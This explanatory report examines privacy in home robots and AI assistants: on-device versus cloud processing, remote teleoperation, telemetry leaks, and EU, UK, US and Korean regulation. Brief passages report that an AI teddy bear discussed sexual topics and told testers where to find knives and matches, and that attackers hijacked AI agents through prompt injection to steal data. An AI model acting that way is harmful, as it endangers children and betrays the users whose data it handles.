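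A robot that collects the laundry has to enter the bedroom, which a camera fixed in the kitchen never records. As they move, many robots measure the distance to every surface and build a map. Even without pictures, a detailed map can show that a family has put a cot in the spare room or a hospital bed in the lounge. A robot with hands can also open drawers and move letters. Touch data is probably the least revealing, although a robot that helps someone out of a chair could record how much support the person needs.

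A humanoid can also do everything a smart speaker does. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a video shared by 1X's chief designer. In it, someone asks a NEO head without a body to pick a film, and the head starts *The Lord of the Rings* on the television. The head was a factory reject, and 1X employees already use such heads to control their homes.

### Why makers want recordings of real homes

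Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "Put the cup in the sink" into movements. Language models could learn from text already on the web, but there was no comparable supply of recordings that pair a robot's camera images with its joint movements, so robot companies have to make their own.

Home robots need recordings from many homes because no two homes are alike. A robot that can clear one kitchen may fail in the next, where the bin is behind a cupboard door. *π0.5* (2025), from the American robot-model developer Physical Intelligence, calls this the biggest challenge in robotics.

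Figure, another Californian maker of humanoids, has measured how much recordings of human behaviour can help its robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without the recordings completed 9%. Figure ran the test itself, but the difference is large enough to explain why robot companies want this kind of data so much.

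People can appear in such data without owning a robot. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes training a robot to find its way through cluttered rooms using only video filmed from a person's point of view. Figure collects data in partnership with Brookfield, a property company that owns more than 100,000 homes.

But a maker may not need recordings from every customer. Physical Intelligence found that its robot did better in new homes as the number of training homes grew, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test home. A company could pay volunteers in that many homes. This argument is weaker for rare accidents, because a mistake that happens once in 10,000 chores may show up only when thousands of robots are at work.

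Robots can learn some skills without any recordings from homes. Figure trained its balance software entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*.

### What runs on the robot

How quickly a robot needs an answer largely determines where the software can run.

| Function | Time available | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
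| Balance and grip | Thousandths of a second | On the robot |
| Avoiding obstacles | Tenths of a second | On the robot |
| Turning an instruction into movement | Up to about a second | On the robot, a nearby computer or a server |
| Conversation and planning a long chore | A few seconds | Often a server |
| Help with a chore the robot can't do | Minutes | Sometimes a remote operator |

Figure's *Helix* uses two models. A 7-billion-parameter model interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and an 80-million-parameter model adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds. Figure says both run on graphics chips inside the robot. If the faster model ran in a data centre with a round trip of 50 milliseconds, each command would arrive ten adjustments late.

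Robots can tolerate some delay if the model plans several movements at once. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0, produces 50 movements at a time, enough for one second on some robots. Each batch took 73 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card, and 86 milliseconds when the robot used the same card over Wi-Fi. A home server could therefore control a robot almost as quickly as a computer inside it, and the video would stay in the house.

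The same technique lets a maker put the model in its own data centre. Google DeepMind did this with Gemini Robotics, introduced in March 2025. A large model ran on servers and a small one on the robot, and together they responded in about a quarter of a second. A robot with this design has to keep sending out camera images while it works. In June 2025, the company announced a version that runs entirely on the robot and can learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations, but still recommended the larger system where local processing wasn't essential.

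1X says that NEO's computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Thor, handles perception, reasoning and safety "without heavy cloud computing", so the robot may still use the cloud for some of this work. The computer comes with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, which is plenty for a local voice assistant.

Electricity is a tighter limit. NEO's 842-watt-hour battery lasts about four hours (钟, 2026, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*), so the whole robot averages about 210 watts. NVIDIA rates the Jetson Thor at 40 to 130 watts, which would be between 19% and 62% of that total. A manufacturer could extend its robot's running time by moving some of the computing to a server.

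### When the fallback is a person

A robot that completes 56% of its chores leaves the other 44% for a person to do. 1X handles the chores its NEO robot can't do through teleoperation, in which an employee controls the robot from a distance. Fortune (2025) reported that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO's every move at its launch in October 2025. 1X expected the robot to do most household tasks on its own by 2026.

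BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains how the service is meant to work. Owners book a session for a chore, and an employee at 1X's headquarters does the chore remotely, seeing and hearing through the robot. Two one-hour sessions a week would produce 104 hours of video a year, or about 234 gigabytes.

Private Cloud Compute and similar systems can't stop a robot's remote operator from seeing inside the home, because a person folding laundry by remote control has to see the laundry. The household's privacy then depends on limiting when the operator is connected and what the cameras show.

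The Jerusalem Post listed three such limits at launch. The owner has to approve each takeover in an app, the software can blur people, and the owner can mark areas as off limits. All three are useful, but they have gaps:

- One person's approval covers everyone at home, including a guest who doesn't know that an operator is watching.
- Blurring protects people from 1X only if the robot does it before sending the video. It also has to work all the time. If software found people correctly in 99.9% of pictures (an invented figure), an hour of video at 30 pictures a second would still contain up to 108 clear ones. Voices, letters and family photographs need separate protection.
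- A robot that stays out of the bedroom can still film through the open door.

1X's statements about training data are harder to reconcile. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X would ask early buyers to agree to let operators look into their homes so that the company could collect training data. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal. But 1X says in its FAQ, quoted by TechRadar, that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build profiles of owners. These statements could both be true if owners can refuse to have their data used for training but still have to let operators watch during a session. It isn't clear whether owners who opt out get the same remote help.

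1X's launch-week *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025) require customers to accept the company's privacy policy. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers website visits, payments and job applications, but not the robot's cameras or its operators. Customers see the terms of sale only when they come to buy the robot, but they can read them and withdraw, because the deposit is refundable until 14 days after 1X invites them to order. 1X says it took orders for 10,000 robots in the first five days.

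Børnich argued that NEO is safer than a human cleaner because the company monitors its operators. This is a fair point about theft and snooping, since few people can watch their cleaner all day, but a cleaner doesn't normally film the house. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that data users believe is private may be open to subpoenas, search warrants and hackers. McGee also said that training a model on someone's data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

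TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers what they thought of a robot that learns from data collected in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, while 48 were happy to let the robot train at home. The largest group, 409 people, were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. The followers chose whether to answer, so the figures are only a rough guide to what buyers would accept.

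There is little evidence yet of how any of this works in customers' homes. In April 2026, 1X said that its own employees would get priority, testing NEO at home, and that deliveries to customers would start that year. Koetsier still called the robot "upcoming" on 3 November. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile written for investors, says that the first consumer deployments have begun, so a few customers may already have one. There appears to be no independent account of a remote session in a customer's home. Tests with employees can't fully replace such an account, because employees know the company and may find it awkward to complain about a colleague who saw too much.

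The robot also seems less independent than 1X had hoped. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reported in July that NEO's new hands were impressive but that it still could not reliably do everyday chores on its own. That month, 钟 cited a WIRED report that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a demonstration video. Unless NEO has improved quickly since then, operators will probably do much of the work in the first homes.

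### What the Unitree G1 sends to its maker

A robot can also send data to its maker when no operator is connected. The best-known evidence concerns the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree that laboratories and developers buy more often than families do. This evidence comes from the security company Alias Robotics, in a long report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), and a shorter paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025).

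Mayoral-Vilches took a G1 apart, studied its software, and on 9 September 2025 recorded ten minutes of messages inside the robot just before it encrypted them. The robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up, sent a status report every five minutes, and reconnected automatically if the link failed. Mayoral-Vilches traced the servers to China and found no notice to the owner and no way to opt out.

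The study is much stronger on what the reports contained than on what else the robot might send:

| Observed in the messages | Found on the robot, but not observed leaving it |
|---|---|
| Battery charge, voltage and temperature | Sound from the microphones |
| Tilt and direction of the body | Video from the camera |
| Position and temperature of the joints | Laser scans and 3D maps |
| Running programs, memory and processor use | Satellite position |

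The data in the right-hand column moves between programs inside the robot, and the G1 also has software that can stream video to a cloud service. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge in the shorter paper that they couldn't confirm from their limited inspection that this data was used for surveillance. The long report's summary, however, lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted.

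According to the report, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, an average of about 2.5 kilobits a second. That is enough data for roughly one minute of compressed speech, or less than a second of ordinary video. The report also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits a second, which is about 400 times higher and would have added up to 77 megabytes over the ten minutes. The two figures can't both describe the data sent. The higher one may be an estimate of the connection's capacity.

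If the byte count is right, the robot wasn't continuously streaming sound or video to that server during the test. It could still have sent a short clip, or it might stream only when someone requests it. The count doesn't include traffic to a separate server that the robot's conversation program uses. Three status reports would account for only about 14,000 of the 187,378 bytes, so most of the traffic remains unexplained.

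*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an analysis by CIIRC, a research institute at the Czech Technical University, is similarly cautious. CIIRC didn't test a robot itself, and it points out that the direct evidence comes mainly from these two papers and that nobody has repeated the work on a large scale across different software versions. The papers also share a lead author, and Alias Robotics sells robot security, so they amount to one study by a company with an interest in the result. CIIRC still takes the risk seriously and notes that even movement data can reveal routines if a company collects it for long enough. A robot that reports every 300 seconds sends 288 reports a day, which would show fairly well when a family uses it and when the house is empty.

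Makris and Finisterre had also found a serious flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots that let someone nearby take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. They first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published their findings after the company stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes for "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" and would release them soon. In the statement as IEEE Spectrum quotes it, Unitree doesn't explain the status reports.

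On-board processing would not have prevented either problem. The G1 already handles its own movement and obstacle avoidance but still sends the reports. An attacker who controls the robot can use its cameras and microphones directly, wherever its models run.

Owners can't easily turn the reports off, because the robot encrypts the reporting program's settings and restarts the program if somebody stops it. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the G1's security is probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot, but some of its protections also keep the owner out. Owners can instead block the servers at the router. CIIRC recommends putting the robot on an isolated network and running its speech and vision models on a nearby computer. Disconnecting the robot from the internet completely gives the most protection, but it then loses updates and some functions.

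### Leaks from robot vacuums and toys

Robot vacuums and talking toys are already in many homes, and some have leaked data in ways that may be relevant to future owners of NEO.

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that it had obtained 15 images taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent these and more than two million other images to Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and contractors in Venezuela had shared the 15 in private online groups. iRobot said the robots were special development models whose users were paid and had agreed to the recording.

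On-board processing would not have prevented this leak, because iRobot was collecting the images to train an on-board model to recognise obstacles. Blurring people before the images left the home would have helped, as would letting fewer workers see the images.

A more recent case involved the Romo, a robot vacuum made by DJI. In February 2026, The Verge reported that an owner, Sammy Azdoufal, had written an app to steer the vacuum with a game controller. When the app connected to DJI's servers, about 7,000 robots in 24 countries responded. Azdoufal could see which rooms they were cleaning and produce floor plans of people's homes, and could also have accessed live video and sound. The servers had checked that Azdoufal was a customer but not which robot Azdoufal owned. DJI fixed the flaw with two updates in February and said it had already found the problem in late January.

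The Romo could navigate the house on its own, but it also sent data through DJI's servers so that owners could check on it from their phones. Keeping the maps on the robot would have prevented part of the leak. DJI could also have had the robot encrypt its video so that only the owner's phone could decrypt it. The servers could then have relayed the video without exposing it to Azdoufal or anyone else.

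The clearest example of the need for local processing is Bondu, a talking soft toy for children. In January 2026, WIRED reported that the researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis had found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's website and read more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations, along with children's names and birth dates. Bondu closed the site within minutes of hearing from the researchers and reopened it the next day with proper access checks. The company said it had found no sign that anyone else had accessed the data.

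If the toy had kept its transcripts at home, a stranger couldn't have read them all from one website. A soft toy has little room for the large battery and memory that a good language model needs, but a phone or home server could run the model instead. Parents could still read the conversations over the home Wi-Fi.

Local processing would also make it harder for anyone outside the home to stop a toy from saying harmful things. In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear that used an OpenAI model, had discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find knives and matches. OpenAI cut off the maker's access to its models. If the model had been inside the bear, the maker would have had to send an update to every bear already sold, and parents would have had to keep the toy away from their children until the update arrived.

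## What have regulators said and required?

Most privacy law regulates organisations that handle other people's data. If conversations never leave a toy or hub, it isn't obvious that any organisation is handling the data, so parts of the law may not apply.

### Does data protection law apply if the maker never receives the data?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines "processing" broadly to include recording, storing or even consulting personal data. A speaker that turns a remark about Sam's insulin into text is therefore processing personal data, even if the text stays on the device. It is harder to determine who is responsible for that processing.

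The family usually isn't responsible under the GDPR, which exempts what people do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Hosts don't have to give their guests a privacy notice, for example. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under an older law with the same exemption, that filming a public space was not purely a household activity. The case concerned František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner who put up a camera after his house had been attacked several times. The camera also filmed the public footpath outside, and its footage helped police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording. Data protection law applied to Ryneš, though he might still have had a good enough reason to film.

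A family that employs someone at home also has duties. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, advises these families to tell a nanny or carer about any cameras and not to film them continuously while they work.

The exemption covers only people. Under the GDPR's introductory text, the law still applies to "controllers or processors" that provide the means for household processing. It therefore applies to the maker only if the maker is a controller, which decides why and how personal data is processed, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf.

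A company can be a controller without seeing the data. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German business was jointly responsible for data that Facebook collected from visitors to the business's page, even though the business received only anonymous statistics. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, reached the same conclusion in its 2021 guidelines on controllers.

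One argument for holding the maker of a closed hub responsible is that the maker decides what the hub listens for, stores and infers, and can change all of this with an update. The maker would reply that customers chose to use the hub for their own purposes, and that nobody treats the maker of a word processor as responsible for its customers' letters. This reply is convincing for downloaded software such as Home Assistant, whose owner can inspect and change everything, but much weaker for a closed hub that builds profiles nobody asked for. No court appears to have ruled on a home assistant that works entirely locally.

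| Situation in the EU | Household | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Home server with downloaded software | Exempt for ordinary family use | Probably not a controller |
| Closed hub that sends nothing out | Exempt for ordinary family use | Disputed |
| Hub that sends the maker usage reports about identifiable homes | Exempt for ordinary family use | Controller for the reports |
| Hybrid or cloud assistant | Exempt for ordinary family use | Normally the controller for what reaches its servers |
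| Doorbell camera that films the street | Controller | Depends on what the maker receives |

The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, but only encourages product makers to do so. If the maker of a closed hub isn't a controller, the GDPR doesn't require it to encrypt the transcripts on the hub.

### The rule about reading a user's device

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, normally requires a person's consent before anyone stores information on their connected device or reads information already there. Article 5(3), which sets this rule, makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for doing what is strictly necessary to provide an online service the person has asked for. The rule is best known for cookie banners, but it also covers speakers and hubs, and it applies even when the information isn't personal.

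Under guidelines that the EDPB finished in October 2024, an app can use information that the device itself produces without triggering the rule, as long as the information stays on the device. The rule may apply if the app sends the information, or anything derived from it, over a network.

On the EDPB's reading, makers would probably need consent even for telemetry methods designed to protect privacy. In the coin-flip method described earlier, each hub's answer is deliberately unreliable, but it is still derived from information on the hub. The model changes that devices send back in federated learning are also derived from information on the device, and neither kind of data is needed to carry out a request such as turning on a light.

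In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed moving part of this rule into the GDPR and adding exceptions. Article 5(3) continues to apply unchanged unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal.

### What the EDPB expects of voice assistants

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wrote its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* before assistants were built on language models, and it assumed that most speech goes to a server. In a footnote, the EDPB writes that if future devices provide some services locally, it "will be necessary to reassess" how the ePrivacy Directive applies. It did part of that reassessment in its 2024 guidelines. Guidelines don't create law, but national authorities use them when deciding whether a company has broken existing law.

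The EDPB assumes that devices detect wake words locally, and it explains why many activate too easily. The detector gives each sound a confidence score, and the manufacturer sets the score at which recording starts. Manufacturers tend to set this threshold low if a server will check the sound again, so that the device rarely misses the wake word. A fully local assistant could do both checks without sending any audio out of the house.

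The EDPB considers it highly unlikely that either exception to the ePrivacy consent requirement covers accidental recordings, and someone who didn't know the device was active can hardly have consented. A provider that notices such a recording while reviewing requests should delete it immediately and not use it for any other purpose.

When a user deliberately makes a request, the provider needs no separate ePrivacy consent as long as it uses the data only to carry out that request. Using the data for advertising always requires consent. Providers normally can't justify training on requests as necessary for the contract, because the assistant already works when the customer buys it. Users should be able to agree to one purpose and refuse another, such as allowing voice recognition but not human review.

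The EDPB also says that keeping recordings or transcripts indefinitely breaks the GDPR's limit on storage, and that providers must set their own limit even if users can delete their data. By default, a privacy-friendly assistant would keep neither recordings nor a list of past commands. Few home servers meet that standard, but their owners usually don't have to because of the household exemption.

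The strongest recommendation for local processing concerns voiceprints, the models that let an assistant tell one speaker from another. The EDPB wants these created, stored and compared "exclusively on the local device". It also wants recognition to start only when a user asks for it. To find one person's voice, an assistant may have to analyse everyone's, including that of a visitor who doesn't know this is happening.

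HomeView follows the first recommendation more closely than the second, because it recognises people on the device but looks and listens for them continuously. Its designers could argue that the display discards the raw data almost immediately, a design the EDPB didn't consider in 2021. Apple would have to resolve this question with regulators if it sold HomeView in the EU.

Under the guidelines, providers should inform guests and accidental users, as well as the account holder, no later than when processing starts, and let them request deletion by voice. The EDPB admits that the duty to inform them could be "especially difficult to fulfil in practice". More practical measures include filtering out background voices and using both light and sound to show whether a device is listening or sending data.

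### The UK's approach to smart products

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own versions of the ePrivacy rule and the GDPR, including the GDPR's household exemption. In June 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on how both laws apply to consumer smart products, from speakers to fertility trackers. The draft covers consent, privacy information, people's rights and security. The ICO argued that people shouldn't have to give up privacy for convenience.

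The ICO says the exemption covers a home camera that films only within its owner's property, but not one that also films beyond the boundary, such as a neighbour's garden. Sound can cross that boundary more easily than a picture. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a judge in Oxford found that a man had breached his neighbour's data protection rights with his doorbell and cameras, and particularly criticised the distance at which they could pick up conversations. An outdoor microphone connected to a local assistant could cause the same problem even if it sent nothing to a company.

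A separate UK law on product security has applied since April 2024. Makers of connected products may not use universal default passwords, must explain how to report a security flaw, and must publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum length for that period.

### Updates and support under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, but most of it isn't in force yet. It became law in December 2024, and its duties start in stages:

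| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are using |
| 11 December 2027 | Makers must meet the rules on secure design, updates and support periods |

The reporting duty already covers products on the market. A maker must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an attack and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

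From December 2027, makers will have to provide free security updates for at least five years, unless they expect people to use the product for less time. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. Updates should install automatically by default where suitable, but users must be able to opt out or postpone them. The product must process only the data it needs and let its owner permanently erase everything on it.

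The Act requires makers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that change what the product does. A household could then fix a flaw without accepting a new feature that uses the cloud. However, makers could argue that separating the updates isn't technically feasible, and the Act doesn't oblige them to keep supporting the old features.

The Act covers the cloud services that a product needs in order to work, so makers of hybrid assistants can't avoid it by moving functions to a server. It also classes general-purpose home assistants, smart locks, security cameras and some connected toys as "important" products. Their makers must follow recognised standards or have an outside body assess the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

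The design and support rules don't apply to units that makers place on the EU market before 11 December 2027, unless the maker later modifies those units substantially. If UGREEN sells its HomeAgent in the EU when shipping starts in January 2027, the rules won't cover the first buyers' units. Those buyers will still have some protection from an older law on radio equipment, which has required internet-connected wireless products to protect networks and personal data since August 2025.

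Neither law would have stopped Amazon from removing the Echo's setting for local speech recognition. EU consumer law lets people cancel a digital service within 30 days if the provider changes it substantially for the worse, unless they can keep the old version at no extra cost. But separate rules cover software built into goods such as speakers, and they contain no equivalent right.

### What the Data Act gives owners

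The EU's Data Act deals with access to data rather than secrecy. Since 12 September 2025, people who own or rent a connected product have been able to ask for the data it generates, free of charge, and have it sent to another company of their choice. They can't use this right to send data to the very large platforms the EU calls gatekeepers, which include Amazon, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to give users access to the data, directly where relevant and technically feasible.

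The Act covers voice assistants only when they interact with a connected product, so it applies to a record of "Turn off the kitchen light" but not to a record of a question about heartburn. The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of either record if a company holds it. The Act also excludes conclusions that a company draws from the data with complex software, and a robot vacuum's maker could try to argue that a floor map is one.

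Before the sale, the seller must tell the buyer what kind of data the product generates, how much, whether it can store the data on the device or on a remote server, and for how long. This may be the most useful requirement for someone comparing products, because it would let them at least partly check vague claims such as "private by design". Small companies, which make many of the new hubs and robots, are generally exempt from these duties.

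Easier access to data can also harm other people in the home. If the owner asks for data about someone else, the company may release it only if the GDPR allows this. But the company can hardly tell from door-lock records which entries belong to the owner and which to the owner's wife.

### The United States: promises, children and biometrics

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC relies mainly on its power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Even a literally true claim can be deceptive. For example, a maker that advertised "your recordings never leave home" could still be misleading people if its speaker sent out written summaries of family arguments.

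The FTC has applied this power to technical claims before. In 2020 it alleged that the video-call company Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could give it access to meetings. Zoom settled without paying a fine. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete videos it had reviewed unlawfully, along with models and other products it had derived from them.

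This approach works best when a company has made a clear promise, because a company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. In 2024, FTC staff looked up 184 smart products and found that the makers of nearly 89% didn't state on their websites how long they would provide software updates. The staff warned that failing to disclose this might break the law in some cases.

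Children under 13 have stronger protection under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires services aimed at them to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting their personal information. The FTC tightened its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by 22 April 2026. The rule now expressly covers voiceprints, forbids keeping children's data indefinitely and requires separate consent for many disclosures to other companies. A service may record a child's voice without first getting a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer a request and deletes it immediately afterwards.

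COPPA applies when a company collects information online, so a toy that sent no data off the device would largely fall outside it. However, makers also have to check the third-party code they use. In September 2025 the US government acted against Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, after the FTC found that another company's code in its app had collected children's locations without parental consent. Doing all the robots' processing on the device would not have prevented this.

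The clearest court test of local processing has come in Illinois, where companies need written consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of a person's face. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), a state appeals court rejected a claim about the iPhone's fingerprint and face recognition. The judges held that Apple didn't possess or collect the data, because it stayed on devices that the customers controlled, and the customers had chosen to use the features. Two years earlier, in *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a federal judge had let a claim about face recognition in Apple's Photos app go ahead. The plaintiffs alleged that the software scanned faces automatically and that users couldn't turn it off.

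Control seems to have been the deciding factor. That reasoning would help Apple against an owner who enrolled on HomeView, but less against a visitor who did not choose to have the display compare their face with the owner's.

About twenty states, including California, have broader privacy laws, which typically let people see and delete the data that larger businesses hold about them. These rights are of little use when a business holds no such data. Laws on secret recording can also apply to households. In California and roughly a dozen other states, everyone in a private conversation generally has to agree before anyone records it. A person who saves a guest's conversation on a home server without asking could therefore break the law, even if no company is involved.

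### South Korea's tests of robot vacuums

South Korean agencies have tested home robots instead of relying on makers' documents. In September 2025 the Korea Consumer Agency and the Korea Internet & Security Agency published a security study of six robot vacuums. The models from Narwal, Dreame and Ecovacs had flaws that could let outsiders see photographs taken inside the home or turn on the camera. The agencies advised all six makers to improve their security.

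That November, Korean police announced that they had arrested four people suspected of hacking more than 120,000 internet-connected cameras, many of them in homes. Many of the cameras had simple passwords. Some suspects had allegedly sold intimate footage.

A test like this can reveal problems that a privacy policy leaves out, but it covers only one version of the software, and the maker could introduce a new flaw in the next update.

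### Why Siri AI isn't on iPhones in the EU

The largest regulatory dispute about a home assistant in 2026 concerns competition law. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for the most important services of large technology companies it designates as gatekeepers, including the operating systems of Apple's iPhone and iPad. Article 6(7) requires Apple to give other companies access, free of charge, to the same operating system features its own services use. If Siri AI can read messages and operate apps, Apple must let rival assistants do so too.

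Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that Siri AI would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software, nor to the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). Macs and the Vision Pro headset were unaffected because the gatekeeper rules don't cover their operating systems (Lefebvre, *Siri AI en Europe*, 2026). That exception shows that Apple wasn't claiming Siri AI itself broke European privacy law.

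Apple objected that regulators wanted it to let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing oversight. It pointed to research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple offered an intermediary called Trusted System Agent to let rivals use the same capabilities safely, and proposed to launch Siri AI while introducing the agent over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

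The Commission gave a very different account of the talks. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Il Sole 24 Ore also quotes him as saying that Apple had failed to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards.

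The two accounts are more compatible than either side suggests. Apple's plan would have let Siri AI use its full capabilities from the first day while rivals waited up to 18 months for theirs, which Apple could call a gradual rollout and the Commission could call an exemption. Apple and the Commission disagree more seriously about whether Apple had a workable design. Apple's announcement doesn't include enough detail about how Trusted System Agent works for an outsider to judge.

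Apple's security argument has some merit. Assistants that can read messages and act in apps are exposed to prompt injection, and having more of them on a phone would give attackers more ways in. But Siri AI faces the same danger, and the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* states that the DMA makes rivals' access subject to the user's consent and lets gatekeepers take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect their systems. Apple's claim that it would have to open the iPhone without essential protections therefore seems overstated, unless the Commission had privately rejected every effective safeguard.

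Competition could help people who want local processing. Apple offers no switch that keeps all of its AI features on the device, but a rival with the same access to apps could offer an assistant that never used a server. Another rival could use that access to collect as much data as possible, and the user's consent would be the main protection against that.

Google faces similar demands. In April the European Commission proposed measures to let competing AI services carry out tasks in Android apps, such as sending an email or ordering food. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute, reported that a binding decision was due by 27 July. A company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated offences.

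The tone between Apple and the Commission has since improved. Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke by video on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026). An EU spokesperson called it a "constructive exchange" and said work was continuing (MacRumors, 2026). But Apple released its new iPhone software in September without Siri AI for EU users, and mobiFlip (2026) reported on 2 November that it was still missing. HomeView, which went on sale elsewhere that month, wasn't coming to the EU either.

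mobiFlip passed on second-hand word from an Apple event that the situation was more optimistic than it looked, and guessed at a launch in spring 2027. It also suspected that the DMA was partly an excuse, since Siri AI was unfinished and didn't yet support German. There is a precedent for a delay that ended. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, recalls that Apple held back its first AI features from EU iPhones in October 2024. It released them there on 31 March 2025. This time Apple gave no date.

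### Which risks the rules cover

| Risk | Main protection | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A company reuses stored requests | GDPR; COPPA for children; FTC action over broken promises | US adults whose provider promised little |
| A device secretly reports to its maker | ePrivacy consent; FTC action over misleading claims | Reports that nobody detects |
| A maker leaves security flaws unfixed | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | Older products, and any product after support ends |
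| An update moves processing to the cloud | GDPR duties once data reaches the company | Any general right to keep local processing |
| A closed hub builds profiles that stay inside it | GDPR, if the maker counts as a controller | Makers that don't |
| An outsider tricks the assistant with hidden instructions | Cyber Resilience Act duties on secure design | Weaknesses that no maker yet knows how to remove |
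| A partner or parent reads the logs | Laws on stalking, abuse and secret recording | Much of the spying that happens inside a household |

Regulators have the most power when data reaches a company, either because local processing failed or because the product never offered it. They have less power when the data stays on the device, but the Cyber Resilience Act will narrow that gap by regulating the product itself. An EU buyer in 2028 should be able to expect years of security fixes for a new hub, whether or not its maker receives transcripts.

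The situation in the last row is the hardest to improve through data protection law because of the household exemption. The exemption is there for a good reason, since few people would want an official to inspect their family's shopping lists and photo albums. But it means that a woman whose husband reads her requests on their home server usually can't use the GDPR to demand a copy of them or have them deleted.
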